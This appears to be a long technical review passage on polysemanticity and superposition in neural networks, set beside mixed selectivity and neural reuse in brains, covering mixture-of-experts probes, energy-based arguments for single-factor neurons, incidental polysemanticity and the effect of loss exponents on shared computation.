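In models with experts, a classifier given a single unit often did nearly as well as one given 64. In dense models, it did much worse with one unit, and adding more units closed only part of the gap. The advantage was larger in models that run a smaller fraction of their experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs about 6 per cent of them, had cleaner units than Mixtral-8x7B, which runs 25 per cent. The total number of parameters doesn't seem to explain the difference. OLMoE and OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same family, both have about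 7 billion parameters, but OLMoE did better while using only 1 billion of them on each token.

The results agree with the prediction, but the method favours models with experts. Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, so the router had already done some of the sorting that the classifier was meant to do. This can also leave an expert with mostly positive examples of the concept. They measured classifiers by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. If 90 per cent of an expert's tokens are positive examples, a classifier that always answers "yes" scores 0.95. Choosing the best of many experts also gives these models more chances of a high score than choosing the best layer of a dense model.

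A good score shows that one unit tracks the concept on the test tokens, but that unit may respond to other things on other tokens. A poor score doesn't prove superposition, since rotation alone can spread a feature over several units, as in the example from Shi and colleagues. Herbst and colleagues expect that some superposition remains, possibly across experts as well as within them.

### Splitting units

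Another way to let a network add units freely is to limit only its number of connections. In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) trained a small dense network, then split each hidden unit into two or four and divided its inputs among the new units. They removed the smallest weights to offset the added output connections, so the number of nonzero weights stayed the same. They then gave the split network and the original the same extra training and compared them.

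In one task, the input was 32 yes-or-no values in eight groups of four, and the network had to detect whether every value in at least one group was "yes". With eight hidden units, its accuracy was 78.7 per cent. Splitting each unit in two while keeping every group together raised accuracy to 99.4 per cent. Splitting the inputs at random raised it to 88.7 per cent, about half the gain.

Random splits help because they break up unwanted combinations more often than useful ones. A unit needs all four of a group's inputs to detect that group. If each input goes to one of the two new units at random, the four stay together one time in eight. Two groups can fully collide only if all eight of their inputs end up in the same new unit, which happens one time in 128. The network has several units to split, so each group has several chances to stay together.

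On image classification tasks, random splits did about as well as splits based on an estimate of which inputs belonged together. Kong and colleagues suspect that the estimate missed the true features, so knowing those features might still be useful. The gains were largest when there were few units for the number of features, as one would expect if the original units were overcrowded.

A comparison network with the same number of units and nonzero weights as the split network, but with overlapping inputs, generally did worse. The improvement therefore seems to come from separating the features, which extra units make possible, rather than from the extra units alone. Gao and colleagues' widened language models support the same conclusion. In both cases, however, the count of nonzero weights left out the units themselves, and Kong and colleagues note that any practical gain in speed would depend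 on hardware and on the overhead of additional activations.

### One factor per neuron

Real neurons use energy when they fire, and their firing rates can't be negative. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) show in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* that these two facts together can favour neurons that each respond to a single factor, meaning a property of the task that varies independently of the others, such as an animal's position.

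The case of two factors shows how this works. Let e<sub>1</sub> and e<sub>2</sub> vary independently between −1 and 1, each with mean 0 and variance σ². A neuron that responds to both has the firing rate

z = m<sub>1</sub>e<sub>1</sub> + m<sub>2</sub>e<sub>2</sub> + b

where m<sub>1</sub> and m<sub>2</sub> are the strengths of its responses and b is its baseline. The baseline has to be high enough to keep z from going below zero even when both factors push it down as far as they can. Independent factors sometimes do this at the same moment, so the smallest possible baseline is b = |m<sub>1</sub>| + |m<sub>2</sub>|. Whittington and colleagues measure energy as the average squared firing rate, which is the variance plus the square of the mean:

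σ²(m<sub>1</sub>² + m<sub>2</sub>²) + (|m<sub>1</sub>| + |m<sub>2</sub>|)² = (σ² + 1)(m<sub>1</sub>² + m<sub>2</sub>²) + 2|m<sub>1</sub>||m<sub>2</sub>|

They keep the neurons' total variance fixed, so the neurons can't save energy by no longer carrying information. This fixes the sum of the first term over all neurons. The second term is the extra energy used by mixing, and it is zero only if one of the factors has no effect on the neuron.

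For example, suppose all values between −1 and 1 are equally likely (σ² = 1/3), and two neurons respond to 0.8e<sub>1</sub> − 0.6e<sub>2</sub> and 0.6e<sub>1</sub> + 0.8e<sub>2</sub>. Each needs a baseline of 1.4, and together they use 2 × (1/3 + 1.96) = 4.59 units of energy. If one neuron instead responds only to e<sub>1</sub> and the other only to e<sub>2</sub>, they carry the same information, but each needs a baseline of only 1 and together they use 2.67 units.

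The two arrangements differ only by a rotation. The theory assumes at least as many neurons as factors, so it explains why neurons might not be polysemantic under that condition, but it doesn't cover the case where features outnumber neurons, as in superposition. It also leaves out the energy needed to maintain neurons, and so treats a neuron that never fires as using none.

In simulations, shallow linear networks separated six mixed factors only when they had nonnegative activity and penalties on both activity and weights. A penalty that made activity sparse did not separate them. Deep nonlinear networks also separated factors, though their early layers stayed mixed when the input was a nonlinear function of the factors. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) uses the same two-neuron argument to explain why the brain has distinct cell types for different variables.

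But a correction to Whittington and colleagues' paper shows that the argument can fail if neurons respond nonlinearly. Two neurons without baselines can replace one neuron with a baseline, with one firing for positive values and the other for negative values. In the correction's counterexample, four such neurons all respond to mixtures of two factors. They use 2/3 of a unit of energy, half as much as the best linear arrangement with equally strong output connections.

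Four neurons in dedicated pairs would also use 2/3, so neither arrangement saves energy in this example. This equality depends on squaring the firing rates. If energy is proportional to the rate itself, as it roughly is when each spike uses a fixed amount, the mixed pairs use about 6 per cent less when both factors are uniformly distributed. But when only one factor is away from zero, they use 41 per cent more, because two neurons have to respond instead of one. Under this assumption, dedicated neurons use less energy when factors are rarely active together, which is also when sharing neurons would cause the least cross-talk.

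Such pairs exist in the retina, where ON cells respond to increases in light and OFF cells to decreases. In *Convex Efficient Coding*, Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026) calculate that splitting a variable between two neurons saves energy when the variable changes often, as in the retina, but not when it is sparse, as they take cortical signals to be. They also show that penalties on connections can change the result. If the inputs for two factors overlap, such a penalty favours overlapping representations of them, which can make neurons mix factors or, in other cases, stop mixing them.

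### Which combinations are possible

The linear theory doesn't require the factors to be independent. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) shows that modularity depends most on whether the factors can reach their extreme values together.

If a neuron responds equally to two uncorrelated factors (m<sub>1</sub> = m<sub>2</sub> = 1) and both can be −1 at the same time, it needs a baseline of 2, which contributes 2² = 4 to its energy. Two dedicated neurons each need a baseline of 1 and together contribute 1 + 1 = 2. But if the sum of the factors never falls below −1.2, the mixed neuron needs a baseline of 1.2, which contributes 1.44. Mixing uses less energy when the mixed neuron's baseline is below √2, or about 1.41.

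The baseline is the same on every input, so even a very rare combination can make mixing inefficient. In the toy model of superposition, by contrast, a rare collision causes an error only when it happens. Dorrell and colleagues constructed a dataset in which removing a single point changed the best arrangement from dedicated neurons to mixed ones. This sensitivity comes from requiring the neurons to represent every input perfectly. When they allowed some error, the best arrangement ignored combinations with very low probability.

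They tested the idea in nonlinear networks with a version of the what-where task. Each image had one lit pixel, and the network had to report which region the pixel was in and its position within that region. When all combinations could occur, different hidden units handled the two answers. Removing combinations of extreme values made individual units increasingly handle both. Removing other combinations, or correlating the two answers while keeping the extremes, had much less effect.

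### Comparisons with recorded neurons

The theory's best biological support comes from the entorhinal cortex, a region involved in navigation. It contains grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced places, and object-vector cells, which fire when an animal is at a particular distance and direction from an object. Whittington and colleagues trained a network to predict both its location and nearby objects, whose positions changed between environments. When activity couldn't be negative, the network developed separate units resembling the two cell types. Without that constraint, the units formed a single group with irregular firing patterns.

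Two experiments published in 2019 seemed to give conflicting results about how rewards affect grid cells. Butler and colleagues found that the grid pattern rotated but still represented only space. Boccara and colleagues found that it warped towards the rewards, so the cells' activity depended on both space and reward. Whittington and colleagues attributed the difference to reward and position being independent in Butler's experiment but not in Boccara's. Dorrell and colleagues reply that they were not independent in Butler's experiment either, since the animals were more likely to find rewards in some places than in others.

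The experiments differed in which combinations were possible. Butler's animals sometimes searched for randomly placed rewards, whereas Boccara's rewards stayed in fixed places throughout a day, which ruled out many combinations. To check this explanation, Dorrell and colleagues trained recurrent networks to keep track of their position and their displacement from a reward, in rooms where rewards were either fixed or randomly placed. The networks kept separate units for space and reward unless every room had fixed rewards, in which case the units became mixed.

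The networks match the pattern in the recordings, but the researchers already knew the results of both experiments. A stronger test would use one group of animals and change only which combinations of position and reward can occur. Dorrell and colleagues also warn that a neuron can look mixed because the experimenter has overlooked a variable. In another simulation, each unit tracked one of three objects. When they analysed only two, units that tracked the third seemed to respond to both of those, because the objects' positions were correlated. But they don't think this explains all mixed selectivity. Some entorhinal neurons respond to both position and velocity, apparently because the animal needs the combination to update its estimate of where it is.

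### When silence is cheap but not free

A silent neuron still needs energy for upkeep, so brains are somewhere between ordinary networks and the idle-unit argument's ideal case. The unit that represents both "written in French" and "mentions a dog" shows the effect of upkeep. Suppose that, for each input, every unit adds F to the total penalty for upkeep and another 1 if it is active, and each missed feature adds 11. Each feature occurs with probability p, independently of the other.

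- With no unit, the network misses both features whenever they occur, at an average cost of 22p.
- A shared unit costs F + 2p(1 − p) + 22p², because it is active when exactly one feature is present and misses both when they occur together.
- Two dedicated units cost 2F + 2p.

Sharing costs less than two dedicated units when 20p² < F. Having no unit costs the least when 20p(1 − p) < F.

| Upkeep (F) | No unit if p is below | Shared unit if p is between | Dedicated units if p is above |
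|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.053 | 0.053 and 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.005 and 0.071 | 0.071 |
| 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 and 0.022 | 0.022 |
| 0 | – | – | 0 |

As maintaining a silent unit takes fewer resources, fairly common features move from shared to dedicated units, but rarer features that were not worth representing at all become worth representing in shared units. If a brain or network has many rare features to represent, the number of features that share units could therefore even increase. Unless maintaining a silent unit takes no resources, some features are always rare enough to share.

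Lennie estimates that the upkeep of a human neuron takes roughly 0.01 to 0.02 times the energy of a strong signal. Nobody knows how much an error harms a brain, measured in the same units, so the probabilities in the table are only illustrative. But the general pattern should still hold, with dedicated neurons for what an animal needs often and shared neurons for what it needs rarely. The entorhinal recordings can't test whether rarely needed things get shared neurons, because an exploring animal always needs to track its position.

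## Is scarcity necessary, and is it enough?

Two results described earlier conflict with the scarcity explanation, which predicts that systems short of parts will share them and systems with plenty will keep them separate. Bullinaria's fully connected networks used every hidden unit for both tasks, even when they had 1,000 units and nine were enough. Elhage and colleagues' toy network had only two units for five features, but when the features were always active, it dropped three of them instead of making features share units.

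Other causes could produce sharing among plentiful parts. Some of them apply mainly to artificial networks and some mainly to brains.

### Sharing by chance

*What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) shows that a network can develop polysemantic neurons even when it has at least one neuron for every feature. The paper calls this incidental polysemanticity because it depends on the network's random initial weights.

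Their preliminary report, *Incidental polysemanticity*, works through the mechanism in a variant of the toy model of superposition. There are n features and m neurons, with m at least as large as n. As before, w<sub>i</sub> is the direction of feature i. Exactly one feature is active on each training input. The loss for feature i is

(1 − |w<sub>i</sub>|²)² + Σ<sub>j≠i</sub> ReLU(w<sub>i</sub> · w<sub>j</sub>)² + λ Σ<sub>k</sub> |w<sub>ik</sub>|

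where w<sub>ik</sub> is the weight between feature i and neuron k. The first term is the error in the feature's own reading, and the second is its cross-talk in the readings of other features. The third is an L1 penalty on the activity that the feature causes in the layer, and λ sets its strength.

At the start, each feature has a small random weight on every neuron. Reducing the feature's error makes each weight grow in proportion to its size, while the penalty shrinks every weight by the same amount. Leaving out cross-talk, which is weak at first, and a constant factor, the size of a weight changes at the rate

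(1 − |w<sub>i</sub>|²) |w<sub>ik</sub>| − λ

Weights larger than λ/(1 − |w<sub>i</sub>|²) therefore grow, and smaller ones shrink. If λ is 0.01 and |w<sub>i</sub>|² is 0.9, the threshold is 0.1, so a weight of 0.3 grows and a weight of 0.05 shrinks. As the small weights disappear, |w<sub>i</sub>|² gets closer to 1 and the threshold rises, until only one weight is left, usually the one that was largest at the start.

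Two unrelated features, such as dogs and airplanes, may happen to have their largest weights on the same neuron. If the weights have the same sign, each feature causes cross-talk in the other's reading, and one or both weights soon fall to zero. If the signs are opposite, the ReLU removes the cross-talk, as it does for the French-and-dog unit, and both features stay on the neuron.

The chance that two given features start with their largest weights on the same neuron is 1/m, and half of these pairs have opposite signs. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, so the expected number of shared neurons is about n²/4m. Experiments with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons agreed well with this formula, which gives the following numbers:

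| Neurons | Expected shared neurons | Share of all neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 64 | 25% |
| 1,024 | 16 | 1.6% |
| 4,096 | 4 | 0.1% |

With 256 neurons, there is one for each feature, so neurons are no longer scarce, but the expected number of shared neurons doesn't fall to one until there are about 16,000 neurons.

These shared neurons even meet both conditions in Shi and colleagues' definition of superposition. The two features overlap because they point in opposite directions along one axis, and a single decoder recovers both. Rotation involves no such overlap. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) uses rotation to explain why some neurons in an image classifier respond to odd combinations of things, such as lipstick and wild boars.

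In Lecomte and colleagues' model, the loss is exactly the same whether two features share a neuron or have one each, because the features never occur together. A commenter on the preliminary report predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if features sometimes occurred together. The researchers agreed that their result depends on features never doing so, but thought this assumption fairly realistic because most unrelated features rarely coincide.

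The L1 penalty could preserve some shared neurons even if their features occasionally interfered with each other. To separate two features, training has to grow a weight from zero on an unused neuron. Because the same weight is used to store and read the feature, a new weight of size δ changes the reading by δ² but adds λδ to the penalty. With δ = 0.001 and λ = 0.01, the reading changes by 0.000001 and the penalty grows by 0.00001. The first small step therefore increases the loss, even if complete separation would reduce it.

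The L1 penalty preserves shared neurons here because it depends on how much activity a feature causes, not on how many features use the same neuron. A feature of strength 1 on a single neuron adds λ to the loss whether or not that neuron already represents something else. In Elhage and colleagues' toy models, features outnumbered units, and the penalty removed superposition by removing the less important features. All the features in Lecomte and colleagues' model are worth representing, so the penalty instead concentrates each one on a single neuron, determined by chance.

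Lecomte and colleagues found that noise in the neurons' activity can also produce incidental polysemanticity. Shi and colleagues report that Lecomte's team observed the mechanism in trained models as well. It is unclear how common the mechanism is in large networks. Engineers rarely train them with an L1 penalty, although the preliminary report suggests that nonlinear activation functions or layer normalization (a step that rescales a layer's activations) might also concentrate features on single neurons.

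### Inherited parts

Anderson begins his account of neural reuse with a passage in which Darwin imagines a man building a machine from old wheels, springs and pulleys. The man might use old parts because new ones are expensive, or because the old ones are at hand.

In evolution, these two reasons can lead to opposite predictions. Suppose each existing circuit has a 1 per cent chance of being useful for a new function. The chance that a brain contains at least one useful circuit is then 39 per cent if it has 50 circuits and 95 per cent if it has 300. If evolution reuses whatever useful circuits it happens to find, reuse should become more common as circuits become more plentiful, but if it reuses circuits because they are scarce, reuse should become less common.

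Ptak and colleagues list both economy and redundancy among the assumptions behind theories of neural reuse. Redundancy makes reuse easier because, when two circuits do the same job, one can take on a new function without the brain losing the old ability. But a brain under strong pressure to save neurons would have few spare circuits. Some reuse may therefore depend on having more circuits than the original functions need.

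Both causes seem to matter in reading. People have been reading for only a few thousand years, which is too short for a dedicated circuit to evolve. According to the neuronal recycling theory, which Ptak and colleagues describe, such a skill has to use tissue that already performs suitable computations and can still change. Faces activate the lower temporal cortex about equally in both hemispheres in people who can't read, but more strongly on the right in people who can. Comparisons across literacy levels suggest that reading gradually takes over part of the left hemisphere's face-sensitive cortex.

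Inheritance explains why reading depends on old visual tissue, since it has no other tissue to use. Scarcity better explains why the response to faces shifts when people learn to read, because reading would not have to displace anything if suitable cortex were plentiful. However, this shift is partly evidence of replacement, whereas neural reuse usually leaves the old function in place.

### Tasks that need the same operation

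Two tasks may also share a circuit because they need the same operation. Yang and colleagues (2019) studied this by training one recurrent network on 20 tasks similar to those in animal experiments. Driscoll and colleagues (2024) found that networks trained on many tasks reuse activity patterns that perform particular computations. For example, tasks that involve remembering a direction on a circle use the same ring of stable states.

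A network with unlimited units could learn a separate copy of the operation for each task, but sharing one copy might help it learn. If five tasks have 1,000 training examples each, a shared circuit can learn from all 5,000, while each of five separate circuits learns from only 1,000. The scarce resource here is training data, so adding more units would not remove the advantage.

*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes features that overlap to save space from features that overlap because the network needs to represent how they are related. The days of the week, for instance, might share dimensions so that their directions can form a cycle.

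Their illustration has five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane, and heads and tails point in opposite directions along a separate line. Unrelated features form the same shapes in toy models when dimensions are scarce, so the arrangement alone does not show why features overlap.

A related problem affects counts of polysemantic neurons in language models. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that a neuron that seems to represent two concepts may be responding to a word form they share. A neuron active for both river banks and savings banks could be detecting the word "bank". Researchers who count such neurons as evidence of compression would overestimate how much the network reuses neurons across concepts, so the paper proposes a measure of this effect.

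### Mixed selectivity

Some tasks require neurons that combine variables. Suppose an animal has to turn left if two cues match and right if they differ. One neuron's activity, a, is 0 or 1 depending on the first cue, and another's, b, is 0 or 1 depending on the second. A linear readout multiplies each activity by a fixed weight, adds the results and compares the sum with a threshold.

Detecting a difference requires the sum to be above the threshold for (1, 0) and (0, 1), but not for (0, 0) or (1, 1). No choice of weights can do this, because the sums for (1, 0) and (0, 1) always add up to the same total as the sums for (0, 0) and (1, 1). If the first two were both above the threshold, at least one of the others would be too.

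A third neuron that is active only when a and b are both 1 solves the problem, because a + b − 2ab is 1 when the cues differ and 0 when they match. Neuroscientists call this neuron's response nonlinear mixed selectivity, since it is not the sum of separate responses to a and b. The solution uses three neurons instead of two, so saving neurons can't be the reason for mixing.

Experiments and simulations have used tasks of this kind. In *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons*, the direction of a mouse's reward depended on whether two cues matched, and the researchers looked in the back of the cortex for neurons that encoded the combination. *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* trained a recurrent network to judge either colour or motion, following a rule given by a cue. About 22 per cent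 of its units responded to both the rule and the stimulus. Some mixing is expected, because the network has to use the rule to select the relevant part of the stimulus.

The best-known evidence that brains benefit from mixing comes from a 2013 study by Rigotti and colleagues. They analysed recordings of 237 prefrontal neurons in two monkeys that had to remember two objects and their order for one of two kinds of test. There were 24 combinations of objects and test, and there are 2<sup>24</sup>, or almost 17 million, ways for a readout to divide them into two groups.

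Rigotti and colleagues estimated that a linear readout of the recorded neurons could make all of these divisions. A readout of simulated neurons that each responded to one variable could make fewer than 2<sup>8</sup>, or 256. Shi and colleagues note that the recorded neurons reached the maximum only after Rigotti's team enlarged the population by resampling it. The number of possible divisions also fell on trials where the monkeys made mistakes, which suggests that the mixing helped them do the task.

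But mixing can make single variables harder to read. Shi and colleagues describe a 2015 analysis by Orhan and Ma, in which neurons averaged their responses to two stimuli. This reduced how accurately a decoder could recover each stimulus, and it did so more than halving the neurons' responsiveness or doubling their variability relative to their average activity. Orhan and Ma suggest that mixing may suit tasks that depend on a combination of stimuli and don't require the brain to recover each one separately.

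*Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* reaches a more favourable conclusion about mixing. In its models, neurons respond to particular combinations of variables instead of averaging them, and at least some mixing almost always makes communication more reliable and efficient for the energy used. Different kinds of mixing can therefore have opposite effects on accuracy. Mixed selectivity is also not completely separate from the economic explanation, because a brain with plenty of neurons might still mix variables to make fewer errors on a limited supply of energy.

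Mixing can also arise without serving any purpose. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* describes a simulated reservoir, a network whose internal connections are random and fixed while only the readout learns. Of its 1,000 neurons, 99.9 per cent had mixed selectivity. For artificial networks, Shi and colleagues report a proof by Hänni and colleagues that suitable random networks, before any training, allow a linear readout of whether any two features are both present. A successful readout therefore doesn't show that a network has learned to combine the features or that it uses the combination.

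However, Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues (2014), in *Hebbian-inspired rewiring of a random network replicates pattern of selectivity*, found that random connections account for only part of the mixing in the monkey recordings. The pattern was closer to that of a network whose connections had changed through a simple form of learning. Dang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex*, found more neurons with nonlinear mixing in the prefrontal cortex of macaques than in the parietal cortex, because more prefrontal cells became selective during a trial. The amount of mixing thus seems to depend partly on what a region does. To explain this difference by scarcity, one would have to show that neurons are in shorter supply in the prefrontal cortex.

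### One hundred functions and 50 neurons

A series of experiments on small networks tests whether scarcity is enough to produce sharing. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, gave a network 100 inputs, most of them zero and the rest between −1 and 1. For each input x, the network had to output x + ReLU(x). A residual connection carried x directly to the output, so a layer of 50 neurons had to compute the 100 ReLUs.

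One neuron can compute one ReLU exactly, so the layer could compute 50 of them and ignore the other 50. An ignored ReLU has an average squared error of 1/6 when its input is active, because the error is zero for negative inputs and averages 1/3 for positive ones. The average over all 100 is then 1/12, or about 0.083.

The trained network had a lower error than this, so it seemed to be computing more functions than it had neurons. But Braun and colleagues suspected that its solution depended less on rare inputs than computation in superposition should. They could not settle the question, and called the behaviour "compressed computation" to distinguish it from computation in superposition.

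Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the residual connection. The network stored its 100 inputs along fixed random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions. Such directions are close to perpendicular, but two of them typically still overlap by about 0.03. The residual connection therefore delivered each input with a little cross-talk from the others, and the layer could reduce the error by cancelling it. Bhagat and colleagues showed that the layer's target was in effect

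y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where x is now the whole list of inputs and the matrix M contains the corrections for cross-talk.

When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the network no longer did better than the 50-function solution on rare inputs. When they trained a network with M and then continued training without it, the error immediately returned to the level of that solution. Making M larger improved performance up to a point, and a random M also worked. They could not fully explain the trained weights. A solution they built by hand from M alone reproduced the general pattern but had a higher error. Shi and colleagues add that the published curves come from single training runs.

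In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection and trained the layer on the ReLUs alone. Each input was active with probability 0.02. With the usual squared error, the network learned half of the functions and ignored the others. The functions did not share neurons, even though neurons were scarce and inputs were rarely active. Stefan Heimersheim is an author of all three papers.

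They then changed the loss to the average fourth power of the error, and the network learned all 100 functions about equally well. Every exponent they tried above 2, from 2.5 to 8, had the same effect. They measured how unevenly the error was spread across functions by dividing its standard deviation by its mean. This ratio is 1 when half of the functions have no error and the other half have equal error. It was 0.999 for squared error and between 0.028 and 0.046 for the higher exponents.

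With the fourth-power loss, each function used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 functions. The set of active neurons identified the function. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one function's activity onto the neurons of a second function that used the same number, the second function always had the largest output. Ignoring half of the functions would have given a loss 28 times the trained network's.

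The exponent matters because sharing replaces a few large errors with many small ones. Suppose one input is active with value 1. If the network ignores half the functions, the error is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, so the average loss is 0.5 whatever the exponent. Now suppose the network shares neurons, and the active function's output is too low by 0.2 while 50 other outputs that should be zero are each wrong by 0.1.

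| Loss | Ignoring half of the functions | Sharing neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared errors | 0.5 | 0.04 + 50 × 0.01 = 0.54 |
| Sum of fourth powers | 0.5 | 0.0016 + 50 × 0.0001 = 0.0066 |

The squared loss slightly favours ignoring half of the functions, while the fourth-power loss strongly favours sharing.

Squared error does not always prevent shared computation. Elhage and colleagues used it to train networks to compute absolute values, and units in those networks did serve several features. The results probably differ because those networks had a ReLU after the output, which removed negative cross-talk, while Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's network had a linear output, so every small error remained. Whether scarcity leads to sharing therefore depends on how much harm cross-talk does, which depends on the loss and on what follows the shared neurons. These experiments don't show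 which case language models resemble, because language models train on a different kind of loss.

### Telling the causes apart

Finding more features than neurons does not identify the cause of sharing, or even its mechanism. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) shows that several mechanisms can compute combinations of features in a layer with far fewer dimensions than features. Changing one condition at a time is more informative, because the proposed causes should lead to different results.

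| Proposed cause | Effect of adding units | What else should affect sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce units | Sharing disappears once each feature can have its own unit | How much harm cross-talk does |
| Chance at the start of training | The number of shared units falls slowly, in proportion to 1/m | The random starting weights |
| Inherited parts | Sharing continues, and may increase | Which circuits existed when the new function appeared |
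| A common operation | Sharing continues | Whether the tasks still need the same operation |
| Useful combinations | Mixing continues | Whether the task still depends on the combination |

In artificial networks, the clearest sign of incidental sharing would be unused neurons alongside shared ones. Researchers could move one feature from a shared neuron to an unused one and continue training. If the loss stayed the same, the network had not needed to share. They could also retrain the network from different starting weights. Pairs of features that share a neuron by accident should change from run to run, but pairs that form because of scarcity may also vary if many features are equally rare and important.

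The preliminary report on incidental polysemanticity proposes separating features that share a neuron by duplicating the neuron, halving the outgoing weights, adding a little noise to the incoming weights and training the network further. The hope is that each copy will keep one feature. This might work, but it would be a poor test of whether scarcity caused the sharing, because the duplicate gives the network an extra neuron and the features might separate even if scarcity was the cause.

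Experimenters can change an animal's task more easily than its number of neurons. They could train animals on a task that depends on a combination of two cues, then change the rule so that only one cue matters. If mixing exists because the combination is useful, it should decline as the animals learn the new rule. It should decline less if it exists because neurons are scarce, as long as the animals still have to remember both cues.

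The preliminary report raised the question of whether most polysemanticity in real networks is incidental or necessary. Nobody has yet measured this, according to Shi and colleagues. Lecomte and colleagues later called for measurements of how much performance a network loses when it avoids polysemanticity.

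## Are parts shared when they are rarely needed together?

One objection to neural reuse is that a brain whose functions share circuits would suffer disabling interference. Anderson replies that in most environments, problems don't all arise at once. Bad weather, many predators, a chance to mate and a food shortage seldom occur together, and when several problems coincide, one usually has clear priority. Similarly, superposition works in toy models because two features can share a unit with little error if they rarely occur on the same input. The best candidate for a principle that covers both systems is therefore that functions should share a part when the system rarely needs them at the same time.

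On this view, interference should increase when people face several demands at once. Anderson's examples are psychology experiments designed to make tasks disrupt each other, and operators of complex machinery, who can face more demands than they can handle, sometimes with fatal results.

Both examples fit, but he has no data on how often problems coincide in nature. The problems he lists also last for minutes or months, while a circuit performs its operation in a fraction of a second. A deer running from a wolf has one problem, yet it needs vision, hearing, memory and movement at the same time. Anderson's survey counted domains like these, which could compete for a shared region even if the deer never faced a wolf and a snowstorm at once.

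### Cross-talk and contention

Using two functions of a shared part at once can cause cross-talk or contention. In cross-talk, the signals of two features mix. For example, a French text about a dog leaves the French-and-dog unit at 0.

Contention arises when two tasks need the same component at the same time. If a circuit can hold only one ordered list, a person who needs it for both fingers and numbers must use it for one at a time or make mistakes. Penner-Wilger and Anderson predicted that some ways of counting on the fingers would cause interference, because the record of which fingers a person has touched would conflict with the numbers those fingers stand for. Experiments have found interference between fingers and numbers, but any theory in which the two share a resource would predict this.

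A network can reduce cross-talk by moving feature directions apart or by filtering out small errors with a ReLU, but resolving contention requires adding a second copy of the component or making one task wait for the other.

A brain may also be able to avoid interference between tasks by making one of them wait. People can walk and talk at the same time, but they can't plan a shopping list while doing long multiplication in their heads. Early psychologists attributed this limit to contention for a central processor that handles one demanding task at a time. *Universal limits to parallel processing capability of network architectures* (Petri, Musslick and colleagues, 2017) instead attributes it to tasks that share representations (patterns of activity that stand for something) and would garble each other if they ran together. Cognitive control, the ability to direct thought and action towards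 a goal, prevents this by making one task wait. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Cognitive Crossroads*, Jonathan Cohen, one of the researchers behind this theory, says that control is a response to the limit rather than its cause.

Sharing can cause problems even when functions are rarely needed together. A reused circuit might send its output to all the functions that use it when the brain needs only one of them. Anderson acknowledges this problem and cites a model by Donnarumma and colleagues, in which a network with fixed connections can still select where its outputs go. The French-and-dog unit doesn't need such a selector, because the sign of its activation shows which feature is present. If a circuit performs the same operation in every use, its output may not show which function needs it.

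### Weighing the saving against collisions

A simple inequality, constructed here as an illustration, expresses the principle for both systems. Let c be the saving from having one part instead of two, P(both needed) the probability that the system needs both functions at once, and L the loss when it does. Sharing is worthwhile when

c > P(both needed) × L

Suppose that sharing a part between two functions saves c, and that the system loses L, which is 100 times c, whenever it needs both functions at once. Suppose also that it needs each function 5 per cent of the time. If the needs are independent, they coincide with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. The expected loss is then 0.25c, which is less than the saving, so sharing is worthwhile. If the needs always coincide, the probability is 0.05 and the expected loss is 5c, so separate parts are better. Only the timing of the needs differs between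 the two cases.

These numbers also limit how many functions one part can serve. Each added function saves another c, but it can collide with every function already there. If all the needs are independent, adding a fourth function increases the expected loss by 3 × 0.25c = 0.75c, and adding a fifth increases it by c, which cancels the saving.

In an artificial network, "at once" usually means on the same input, but the relevant period in a brain may be longer. Musslick and Cohen (2019) examined how a shared representation that persists after one task can interfere with the next. They use this interference to explain why people take extra time to switch tasks, and why they are slower to respond to the second of two signals in quick succession (the psychological refractory period). They also found that the harm from sharing depends on how much the tasks conflict, so L can be small even for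 tasks that often occur together.

### Features that occur together

Elhage and colleagues tested the effect of timing by making features in their toy model switch on and off in sets. In one experiment, a layer with ten dimensions had to represent 20 features, divided into two sets of ten. The features within a set were always active together, but the two sets switched on independently. After training, the ten features in each set had nearly perpendicular directions, so almost all the overlap was between sets. Each feature therefore shared dimensions mainly with features that were less often active at the same time as it was, as the inequality predicts.

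They also tried sets in which only one feature could be active at a time. When a network had two dimensions for two pairs of such features, it learned to represent the features in each pair as opposite directions.

The pattern changes when there are too few dimensions to keep correlated features perpendicular. With three correlated pairs in two dimensions, training placed the members of each pair side by side. In opposite directions, they would have cancelled each other every time they occurred. When features were active on about 5 per cent of inputs or fewer, each kept its own direction. As they became more common, the pairs merged one by one, until all three had merged by about 25 per cent. A merged pair preserves the combined strength of its two features but loses the difference between them.

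So features that nearly always occur together can also share a unit, and extending the French-and-dog example shows why. Suppose two yes-or-no features each occur with probability p, and a fraction r of each feature's appearances coincide with the other. If the features push a unit in opposite directions, the decoder misses both whenever they coincide, and the expected squared error is 2rp. If they push it in the same direction, its activation is 0, 1 or 2, and the decoder can estimate each feature as half the activation. This estimate is exact when both or neither are present. When only one is present, the estimate is off by a half for each feature, so the expected squared error is (1 − r)p.

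| Fraction of appearances that coincide (r) | Error with opposite directions | Error with the same direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02p | 0.99p |
| 1/3 | 0.67p | 0.67p |
| 0.9 | 1.8p | 0.1p |

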